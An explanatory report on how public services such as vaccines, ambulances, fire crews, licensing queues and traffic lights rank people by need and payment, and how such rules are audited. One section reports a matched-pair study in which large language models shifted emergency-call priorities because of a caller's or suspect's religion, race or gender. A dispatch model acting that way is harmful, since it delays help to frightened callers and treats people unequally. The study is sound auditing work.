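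In their model, the government can see a person's group, such as nurses or people over 65, but not everything that matters about the person. Before being vaccinated, each person either stays home or goes out and risks infection. The vaccine lets them have both safety and a normal life, so it gives them whichever one they had been giving up:

willingness to pay = the smaller of the value of going out and the value of avoiding infection

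Suppose a retired woman values going out at $400 and avoiding infection at $5,000. Without the vaccine, she would stay home and avoid infection anyway, so the vaccine is worth only $400 to her. Her offer is therefore low, even though infection would be very dangerous for her.

The government also counts the benefit to other people. Vaccinating someone who goes out protects those they meet, and vaccinating someone who stays home lets others enjoy their work or company again. The value of giving a free dose to a random member of a group is

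average of (welfare weight × willingness to pay) + average benefit to others

If all doses are free, the government should finish vaccinating the group with the highest value before starting on the next. If it can charge, the best method within each group depends on who would pay most:

- Poorer ride-share drivers are more likely to keep working and spreading the virus, but can pay less. A price would send doses to the wrong drivers, so a free lottery is better.
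- Business owners with savings are more likely to close during a pandemic, and can pay more. If reopening would greatly help their employees, a price sends doses to the right owners.

A group should get doses immediately and for free if even its low bidders are worth vaccinating before anyone outside it. Frontline health workers may qualify because they protect so many others. In the model, a high welfare weight alone never justifies free priority, because every group includes some people who place no value on the vaccine.

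The result also depends on how much the government values revenue. Suppose a free dose for a nurse does $3,000 worth of good, and a millionaire would pay $10,000 for one. If the government values a dollar of revenue at a full dollar, it should sell to the millionaire first, even if it gives her welfare no weight. If it values a dollar of revenue at only 20 cents, the sale is worth $2,000 and the nurse should go first. Akbarpour and colleagues think the most likely reason governments don't sell early doses to millionaires is that people find the idea repugnant, a factor their model leaves out.

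Akbarpour and colleagues also give an example of how a price can help people in need. Half the population is medically vulnerable, half is rich, and the two traits are unrelated. There are enough doses for 75% of people, but the government can't tell who is vulnerable. A lottery reaches 75% of the vulnerable. If the government instead charges a small price that all the rich will pay, but that poor people will pay only if they are vulnerable, the same number of doses reaches every vulnerable person. Everyone rich also gets a dose, so only the poor who are not vulnerable go without. Akbarpour and colleagues admit that the example exaggerates how well prices work.

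For ambulances, the framework suggests free service for the most urgent codes and perhaps prices for the mildest. A price adds less information when a group's label already reveals a lot about need, as "not breathing" does. Unlike vaccinating a nurse, treating a heart attack doesn't usually protect other people, so the case for free priority needs another basis. It may be that nearly everyone with a heart attack needs help badly, which leaves little reason to sort them by what they would pay. The model gives less reason to reject a very high bid from someone outside the group. Excluding such bids altogether requires either giving revenue little weight or accepting a moral objection to selling places.

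### Ambulance bills, fire subscriptions and private crews

Even where callers can't pay for higher priority, a private company may charge for the ambulance ride. Seattle's contractor, American Medical Response, handles most of the city's ambulance responses, about 50,000 a year, and bills patients. Fear of that bill could stop someone from calling.

Some rural fire services in the United States sell protection by subscription. In 2010, firefighters from South Fulton, Tennessee, let a house outside the city burn down because its owner had not paid a $75 annual fee, but they protected a neighbor who had. Subscriptions avoid the need to bid during an emergency, when people can't. Many people would still object to them, because the firefighters were already there and could have put out the fire.

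The city's defense was that nobody would pay in advance if people could pay $75 once their house was on fire. That justifies charging latecomers much more, but not refusing them. The city could have put out the fire and billed the owner for the full cost, though it might have had trouble collecting. A compulsory tax avoids both the incentive to wait and the difficulty of collecting after a fire.

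In California, some insurers and wealthy homeowners hire private crews to protect houses during wildfires. A crew that brings its own engine and water adds capacity, much like a new toll lane, and may free public firefighters to work elsewhere. But if it draws on the hydrants that public crews use or blocks a narrow road they share, it leaves the neighbors with less protection.

Public money matters more than any of these payments. It can help without changing anyone's rank, as New York's road charge may have done by speeding up ambulances. It also determines where crews are stationed. In San Diego, nine in ten fire crews reached the most serious medical calls and traffic accidents within 7 minutes 37 seconds in the fastest council district and 9 minutes 24 seconds in the slowest. The auditor found no sign that historically underserved districts got slower service. Two of them were among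 the three fastest, and response times were longer in more spread-out districts with fewer calls.

Budget cuts can still make patients wait longer. To save about $615,000, San Diego removed a fire engine that ran during peak hours in its busiest district. In its last year, the engine answered 8% of the district's most serious calls.

### The minute San Diego spends sorting calls

San Diego used to send a fire engine and an ambulance together to every medical emergency, then cancel the engine if triage showed that the patient didn't need it. Since the 2019 fiscal year, it has generally waited for triage before sending the engine. The auditor compared the two methods using calls from mid-2022 to mid-2025 that both vehicles went to.

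| | Engine sent at once | Engine sent after triage |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay before sending the engine | None | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| Average time until the first crew arrives | 5 minutes 26 seconds (estimated) | 6 minutes 24 seconds |
| Engines canceled on medical calls | 21% | 9–10% |

The most seriously ill patients thus wait an average of 58 seconds longer so that engines don't go to people who don't need them. The department says the change keeps engines free for other emergencies and reduces crew fatigue. Its own recent analysis put the delay at 56 seconds, but its trial before adopting the method had found a delay of only five seconds.

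The 58 seconds may overstate the delay from triaging first, because the estimate assumes that the nearest engine would still have been free if engines had been sent at once. Suppose the next engine takes four minutes longer. Sending engines at once would then lose its advantage only if it made the nearest one unavailable for about one more serious call in four. That seems unlikely, because triage takes less than a minute and a half and most canceled crews would not yet have left the station. The auditor also thinks sending engines at once would probably speed up responses overall, though the department says only a trial could measure the effect precisely.

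A cheaper improvement might be for crews to leave sooner. They took an average of 2 minutes 54 seconds to leave after an alert for a serious medical call, although the fire department's limit is 90 seconds by day and two minutes at night. They left 11 seconds faster for fires, even though fires require more protective clothing. The department had not routinely reported any of these trade-offs to city leaders, but has agreed to do so every year.

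### AI prompts on Seattle's medical calls

Since December 2023, software from the Danish company Corti has monitored all medical 911 calls in Seattle. When it identifies a caller who might not need an ambulance right away, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the call to nurses in Texas. Beekman (2026) reports in *Report finds Seattle 911 calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* that the fire department did not tell callers or hold a public review. Dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt.

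The nurses can give advice, arrange other care or order an ambulance. The fire department says transfers to them rose by 32% after the prompts began, correcting an earlier figure of 50% from Corti. The department's medical director had also hoped dispatchers would use the nurse line more consistently, but they did not. In May 2026 the department had no public figures on whether patients were better or worse off. The University of Washington is now evaluating the system.

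A wrong transfer can harm the caller because it moves them into a queue with no time limit. Beekman reports in *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle's 911 call triage under scrutiny* that AMR's ambulances once had to reach less urgent patients within an hour at least 90% of the time. In 2022 the city exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from any time standard and stopped tracking how long those patients waited. More than 4,600 ambulance rides were exempt in 2025.

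Money may matter here too. AMR paid almost $1.4 million in penalties for late ambulances in 2021, and its parent company runs the nurse line, so AMR has a financial reason to prefer calls that come through the nurses. But Corti is a separate company, the dispatchers work for the city, and there is no evidence that AMR's finances influence the prompts.

The best-known case on the nurse line happened before the prompts existed. In April 2022, Pamela Hogan, who was 71, called 911 because knee pain kept her from getting out of bed. A dispatcher transferred her to a nurse, who ordered an ambulance. She called back several times and mentioned that she had congestive heart failure, but the ambulance took more than ten hours to arrive and left without finding her. Weeks later, she was found dead in her apartment. It is unclear when she died or whether the delay contributed, and phone records suggest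 she was still alive two days after her first call. AMR settled her estate's lawsuit in summer 2026.

The AI prompts began 20 months later, so they can't have played a part. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), a machine-written summary, wrongly links the two.

Hogan's case does show a weakness of ranking by need alone. Before an ambulance set out for her, AMR reached three dozen patients who had called after her and had not gone through the nurse line. A low-ranked caller can wait indefinitely if more urgent calls keep coming in. A dispatch system can prevent this by raising a caller's priority over time, setting a maximum wait, or reassessing anyone who calls back.

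After the reports, the chair of the city council's public safety committee said the city should track these waits and consider limiting them (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). AMR would have to agree, because its new five-year contract, signed in 2025, keeps the exemption.

The fire department has been more open about another Corti product, which takes notes for ambulance crews. Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) says crews will tell patients about it before turning it on, and won't use it if a patient objects. Doing the same on a 911 call would be harder because even a short announcement takes time, but the city could tell residents about the dispatch prompts before they need to call.

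## How the weight given to payment is set, challenged and checked

An operator that sells priority puts a price on other people's waiting time, even if it never writes that price down. Suppose a city licensing office sells places in a fast line for $20 and always serves that line first. On a busy morning, a buyer passes 15 people and spends four minutes at the counter. Together, the others wait an extra 60 minutes, so the office has charged 33 cents per minute of delay. On a quiet afternoon, a buyer passes two people and delays them by a total of eight minutes, at $2.50 a minute. Nobody at the office chose either rate. The office also set no limit on how long a person can be delayed, so someone who has waited two hours still goes behind someone who has just paid.

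Any paid tier has such a rate unless it adds enough capacity that nobody else waits longer. For a toll lane converted from a free one, the rate is the toll revenue divided by the minutes that drivers in the remaining lanes lose.

### A rule with a stated exchange rate

The office could choose the rate openly. As an illustration, suppose it ranks everyone with the same level of need by

score = minutes waited + β × dollars paid

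and serves the highest score next. β (the Greek letter beta) is the number of minutes of waiting that a dollar counts for. If β is 0.5, a dollar counts as half a minute.

Everyone's score rises by one each minute, so the difference between two people's scores stays the same while both wait. Someone who pays p dollars therefore ranks equally with someone who pays nothing and arrived βp minutes earlier. If the office caps payments at $10, a payer can gain at most 0.5 × 10 = 5 minutes, and so can never overtake someone who arrived more than five minutes before them.

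Suppose four people are waiting when a clerk becomes free at 9:06.

| | Arrived | Paid | Counts as arriving | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 9:00 | $0 | 9:00 | 2 |
| Hana | 9:03 | $10 | 8:58 | 1 |
| Iris | 9:04 | $4 | 9:02 | 4 |
| Jo | 9:06 | $10 | 9:01 | 3 |

Hana overtakes Gus, but Jo can't, because she arrived six minutes after him.

The guarantee limits who can overtake Gus but not how many people do. If 20 people arrive in the five minutes after him and each pays $10, he could wait 20 minutes longer, assuming each takes a minute to serve. The office can prevent this by also limiting how often it serves payers out of turn. If it serves at most one in every four people out of turn, payments can lengthen anyone's wait by only about a third.

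The office can put need first by sorting requests into classes, serving every urgent request before any mild one, and using the score only within a class, so that payment never moves a mild case ahead of an urgent one. People in the lowest class would still need protection from endless waits, as low-ranked ambulance callers do.

A softer design gives urgent requests a head start of, say, 30 minutes. The designer must then decide whether payment counts between people in different urgency classes, and ignoring it leads to a contradiction. Suppose Kim and Lou have mild problems. Kim arrived at 9:00 and paid nothing, while Lou arrived at 9:04 and paid $10, so Lou goes before Kim. Mia has an urgent problem and arrived at 9:32, which counts as 9:02. If the office ignores Lou's payment when it compares him with Mia, Kim goes before Mia and Mia goes before Lou. Each of the three is behind one of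 the others, so nobody can go first.

The office can avoid this problem by counting payment in every comparison, but then payment sometimes outweighs need. Or it can keep the classes strict and move anyone who has waited too long up a class, regardless of what they paid.

### Four measures of fairness at a traffic light

Traffic engineers already build similar weights into signals. Riehl and colleagues designed a controller for Esslingen that uses a weight, α, to balance the load on the busiest road against waiting on the others. They also tried a version without α. When a car reaches a red light that still has long to run, this version moves a fixed number of seconds of green from the other direction to the car's direction, then returns them in the next cycle.

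They ran each controller 20 times on simulated weekday afternoon peak traffic, and used a different measure for each of their four standards of fairness. Lower values are better in every column. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every vehicle has the same delay and approaches 1 if a few vehicles have nearly all the delay.

| | Gini of delays (egalitarian) | Longest delay (Rawlsian) | Total travel time (utilitarian) | Average delay (Harsanyian) |
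|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adaptive lights | 0.509 | 878 seconds | 326 hours | 127 seconds |
| With a penalty for waiting | 0.499 | 852 seconds | 314 hours | 114 seconds |
| With early switching | 0.496 | 808 seconds | 331 hours | 129 seconds |
| Longest queue first ("max-pressure") | 0.577 | 1,247 seconds | 329 hours | 145 seconds |
| Fixed timings | 0.641 | 2,677 seconds | 411 hours | 325 seconds |

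The penalty for waiting improves on the standard lights by all four measures, so a city could adopt it without settling which measure is right. Choosing between the two new designs does depend on the measure, because early switching does better for equality and for the worst-off driver, while the penalty does better for total and average time. The differences in the longest delay are uncertain because that figure varies by several minutes between runs.

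Drivers would need more than a published value of α to understand how the lights work. Under the formula, long waits on the side road can stop the main road's green light from getting longer but can't shorten it. The researchers also tuned the controllers' settings for efficiency, by minimizing average delay, even in the design meant to make the lights fairer. They suggest tuning for fairness as well in future work.

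Riehl and colleagues conclude that the penalty reduces discrimination against side roads. Median delay fell from 138 seconds to 129 for drivers starting on side roads and from 115 to 98 for drivers starting on the main road, so the gap between them grew from 22 seconds to 31. Whether this counts as less discrimination depends on whether it is judged by side-road drivers' delay or by the gap.

*Distributive Perimetral Queue Balancing Mechanisms* (Riehl, Künstler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four measures to traffic lights that limit how many cars enter a crowded district. Balancing the queues at the entrances improved fairness most when some entrances were much busier than others. *C-EQ-ALINEA* (2026), a design for traffic lights on highway entrance ramps, includes a similar measure, a test of proportionality that weights the average delay on each ramp by its traffic.

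The four measures used in Esslingen would not detect the sale of priority at the four-car junction. Changing the order there only changes who waits how long, so the Gini coefficient and the longest, total and average waits are the same whether the cars go by lottery or by bid. They would be the same even if one poor driver went last every day. An operator would have to add up each person's waits over many trips to notice that.

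### New York's published promises

New York City publishes how quickly it intends to respond to residents' reports, so residents can check whether it does. Its parks department promises to respond within 8 days to reports of illegal tree damage and within 14 days to reports of hazardous trees. *Redesigning Service Level Agreements* (Liu and Garg, 2024) found that the department missed many of these deadlines and generally inspected hazards sooner than illegal damage, the reverse of what the deadlines imply. In 2019 the department received 93,570 requests for inspections and carried out 51,610.

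Liu and Garg designed a method for setting promises the city could keep. The city decides how many inspections each borough gets and how to divide them among types of problem. In the basic model, a borough's cost is the number of incidents of each type, multiplied by their risk and by the days promised, then added up. The city minimizes

γ × total cost + (1 − γ) × cost in the worst-off borough

where γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the weight on efficiency. Suppose the plan with the lowest total leaves one borough with a cost of 15 and another with 10, while the most equal plan leaves both with 13. Equality raises the total from 25 to 26 but lowers the worst-off borough's cost by 2. The equal plan is better if γ is below two-thirds, and the efficient plan is better if γ is above it. A city council could debate that number directly.

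In the model, equality requires little sacrifice when boroughs face similar risks or when the city has more than enough inspectors. Liu and Garg then simulated the 2019 requests under thousands of plans. The table compares three of these plans with what the department did.

| Plan | Total cost | Inequality between boroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Most efficient | 10% lower | 18% higher |
| Balanced | 9% lower | 40% lower |
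| Most equal | 6% higher | 72% lower |

The balanced plan beats the department's record on both counts, but it would cut Queens' share of inspections from about 40% to 33%. The most equal plan would cut it to 25%. Queens produced 40% of the requests.

These results also depend on choices that γ does not show. In the simulation, Liu and Garg replaced the worst-off borough's cost with the gap between the best-served and worst-served boroughs for each type of problem, because the original measure led to plans under which boroughs with few incidents were served badly. They also assigned their own importance scores to the types of problem, because inspectors' risk ratings differed less than parks staff thought they should. Both choices seem reasonable, and the department took part in the discussions, but a Queens resident who wanted to contest the plan would need to know about these choices.

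An operator with a paid tier could make similar promises. The licensing office might promise that nine in ten people who pay nothing will be served within 20 minutes, and publish the cap on payments, the share of people it serves out of turn, and β.

### Who can challenge the setting

Legislatures have the most power over the weight given to payment. They can ban payment, cap it or require a minimum standard for the ordinary tier, as federal law does by limiting how often express lanes may slow below 45 miles an hour. Regulators can set more detailed rules and revise them as conditions change, but only within the authority a legislature has given them. Courts often decide whether regulators have that authority, as the Sixth Circuit did with the American net neutrality rules.

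Users can complain, but people in the ordinary tier rarely know how much longer they waited because others paid. The licensing office could print on each person's receipt how many payers went ahead of them and how many minutes that added. A pattern across many receipts would be better evidence than one person's long wait.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates some allocators directly. It classes AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets dispatch priorities as *high-risk*. The European Commission's examples include software that listens to a call and helps the call taker judge how severe the emergency is. Seattle's undisclosed system would probably fit that description if it operated in Europe. Software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not high-risk.

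Under the EU's AI Act, AI used in road traffic systems is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes a safety component as one whose failure could endanger people's lives and health. That probably includes AI that prevents two conflicting directions from getting a green light at the same time, but not AI that only sets a toll. A hand-written scoring rule like the licensing office's may not count as AI, because the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

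The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, document how the system works, and build in automatic logs and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, it also requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use AI for dispatch, and it lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously harms them. Neither provision covers road traffic systems. None of the Act's duties sets how much payment may count, so a service could comply fully and still sell priority, unless another law forbids it.

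The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation of July 8, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. They will now apply to emergency dispatch and to safety components in road traffic from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into certain regulated products from August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026).

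One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that developers could use to show compliance. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes mostly postponed the law's requirements for high-risk systems and left them too demanding.

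Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service even one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The 2024 text set a separate deadline of August 2, 2030, for systems intended for use by public authorities, which run much of emergency dispatch.

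Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask for a high-risk system's documentation. Under the amendment, they send these requests to the national authority that supervises the market, which must respond without undue delay. The bodies keep any existing power to question operators directly.

### Checking the log and running it again

An auditor checking a paid tier needs a log of every request's arrival time, need class, payment and time of service, along with the version of the rule in force. To check the licensing office's five-minute guarantee, the auditor can search the log for anyone who was still waiting when a payer who arrived more than five minutes after them was served.

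Liu and Garg similarly looked for breaches of order of arrival. Between 2019 and 2023, New York's inspectors visited 102,560 trees that residents had reported as hazards. They reached 29.2% of these trees after visiting a hazard in the same borough that was reported later. The department intends inspectors to work in order of arrival within each category, and its software sorts reports by age. But a breach does not prove favoritism, because an inspector may have gone to the more dangerous tree first or visited two nearby trees on one trip.

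The log must also include people who never got service. If an auditor counts only completed inspections, a department can improve its average response time by ignoring difficult requests. In Liu and Garg's basic model, the shortest possible response times come from inspecting nothing. Their simulation therefore assigns a 100-day wait to each request that inspectors never reach.

The auditor can then measure the effect of payment by replaying the log with β set to zero. Suppose each of the four people at the licensing office takes five minutes to serve.

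| | Served with β = 0.5 | Served with β = 0 | Effect of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus (paid $0) | 9:11 | 9:06 | 5 minutes later |
| Hana (paid $10) | 9:06 | 9:11 | 5 minutes earlier |
| Iris (paid $4) | 9:21 | 9:16 | 5 minutes later |
| Jo (paid $10) | 9:16 | 9:21 | 5 minutes earlier |

The payments total $24 and shift ten minutes of waiting from Hana and Jo to Gus and Iris, or $2.40 per minute shifted. Iris waits longer despite paying, because Jo paid more. The office would not learn this from its revenue figures.

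A replay assumes that the same people would have arrived at the same times without the paid tier. This assumption is fairly safe for cars already at a junction, but less so where a fast line draws in extra customers, as at Corvalan's public hospital. A replay there would understate the harm to people in the free line, because it would keep those extra customers in the queue.

A rule that does well on the log used to design it may also do worse on new requests. Liu and Garg based their plans on 2019 data and tested them on requests from later years. Compared with what the department did, the balanced plan cut the total cost by 12% in 2021 and 14% in 2022. They left out 2020 because a tropical storm had caused many of that year's requests.

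### Testing with matched pairs

A log can't show how the software would have treated the same request from a different person. Auditors can test this by submitting pairs of requests that are identical except for one detail. At the licensing office, a $4 payment should be worth exactly two minutes no matter who makes it or where they live.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, used matched pairs to test eleven large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They wrote 15 pairs of emergency calls, five each on religious appearance, gender and race. In the religion and race pairs, one version mentioned a person's Islamic dress, Muslim name or black skin and the other did not. In the gender pairs, a man in one version was a woman in the other. Each model was told to consider only the incident and choose one of five priority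 levels, from a report that needs no officer to an immediate specialist response. Each model read each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, producing 19,800 outputs in total.

The added details made almost no difference when violence was clearly under way. In six such scenarios, the average shift in either direction was 0.015 of a level. It was 0.207 in the other nine, which included a man loitering and a bag left at a subway station. Those calls require more judgment, and people find them harder too. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of incidents in progress but only 83% of others.

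The direction of the shift depended on the scenario. Signs that the man who left the bag was Muslim raised the priority by an average of 0.39 of a level in English. Similar signs lowered it by 0.23 for a man standing near a monument with a backpack, mainly because of a few models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered it by 1.67 levels. When a caller reported that a man had followed her home, describing him as Black lowered the priority by 0.22. An auditor who looked only for exaggerated suspicion would miss the danger that police respond too slowly to a frightened caller. Averaging the signed shifts would also hide much of the problem, because increases and decreases cancel out.

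Results in one language did not reliably predict results in the other. The average shift from changing someone's gender was 0.079 in English and 0.154 in Mandarin, while the shift from mentioning race was 0.109 in English and 0.055 in Mandarin. The models also differed widely, from an overall average of 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2.

The calls were invented, and 15 pairs are too few to estimate how often bias would affect real ones. The 30 readings were also not fully independent, because the researchers varied only the caller's opening and closing words, used ten combinations three times each, and set the models to avoid random variation. Their statistical tests treat the readings as 30 separate trials and so probably overstate the certainty of the results. The study is more useful for its method, which an agency could apply to calls from its own area and to the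 exact model it plans to use.

### Comparing outcomes by income and area

A system can pass every matched-pair test and still leave poor people waiting longer, because fewer of them pay. An auditor therefore has to compare what different groups receive. Few operators know their users' incomes, but an auditor can use the median income of each user's neighborhood, as Cook and Li did for the toll lanes near Seattle. The useful figures for each neighborhood are the share of people who pay, the typical wait of those who don't, and the minutes people gain or lose compared with the β = 0 replay.

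The areas should be small, because large ones can combine a well-served neighborhood with a badly served one. Liu and Garg found that better plans could substantially reduce costs in most of New York's census tracts, even though the gains for whole boroughs were modest.

A difference between areas is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the weight given to payment is wrong. People in one district may have more urgent needs, make more requests at busy times, or live farther from the nearest station.

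### Unfairness built into roads and stations

An auditor who examines only the rule can miss a problem that no rule could solve. *Structural Ethical Infeasibility in AI-Enabled Infrastructure Systems* (2026) shows this with an invented city of eight zones and three ambulance depots. The older depots are in the north and center, while more of the demand is now in the south. Ambulances should reach every zone within eight minutes, but the nearest depot is nine minutes from one southern zone and 11 from another.

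None of the 3⁸ = 6,561 ways to assign the eight zones to the three depots meets the standard. Sending the nearest ambulance gives an average response time of 5.25 minutes, but Black and Hispanic residents wait longer on average than the white majority because more of them live in the south. The largest gap between groups is 2.35 minutes.

Suppose a regulator requires a gap of no more than two minutes. The fastest plan that complies sends ambulances to two northern zones from a depot farther away. This reduces the gap to 1.78 minutes, but only by making everyone wait longer, by about 47 seconds for the majority, 14 for Black residents and 16 for Hispanic residents. An audit that measured only the gap would count this as an improvement.

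With a fourth depot in the south, ambulances meet the eight-minute standard everywhere. The average response falls to 4.07 minutes, the longest to six, and the largest gap to about half a minute. The example leaves out the cost of the new depot. It also assumes that depots never run out of ambulances, so a real city would need to allow for busy periods. Even so, it is a good reason to check whether any dispatch rule could meet the standard with the city's existing stations before changing the rule.

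Buildings and roads can also make the same paid tier worth more in one place than another. Suppose the licensing office has two branches, both with β at 0.5. People wait two minutes at one branch and 12 at the other, which has too few clerks. A $4 payment, worth two minutes, takes a new arrival to the front at the first branch but only past the people who arrived in the last two minutes at the second. A matched-pair test would show that the software treats customers at both branches identically, so the auditor would have to count the clerks to find the cause of the difference.
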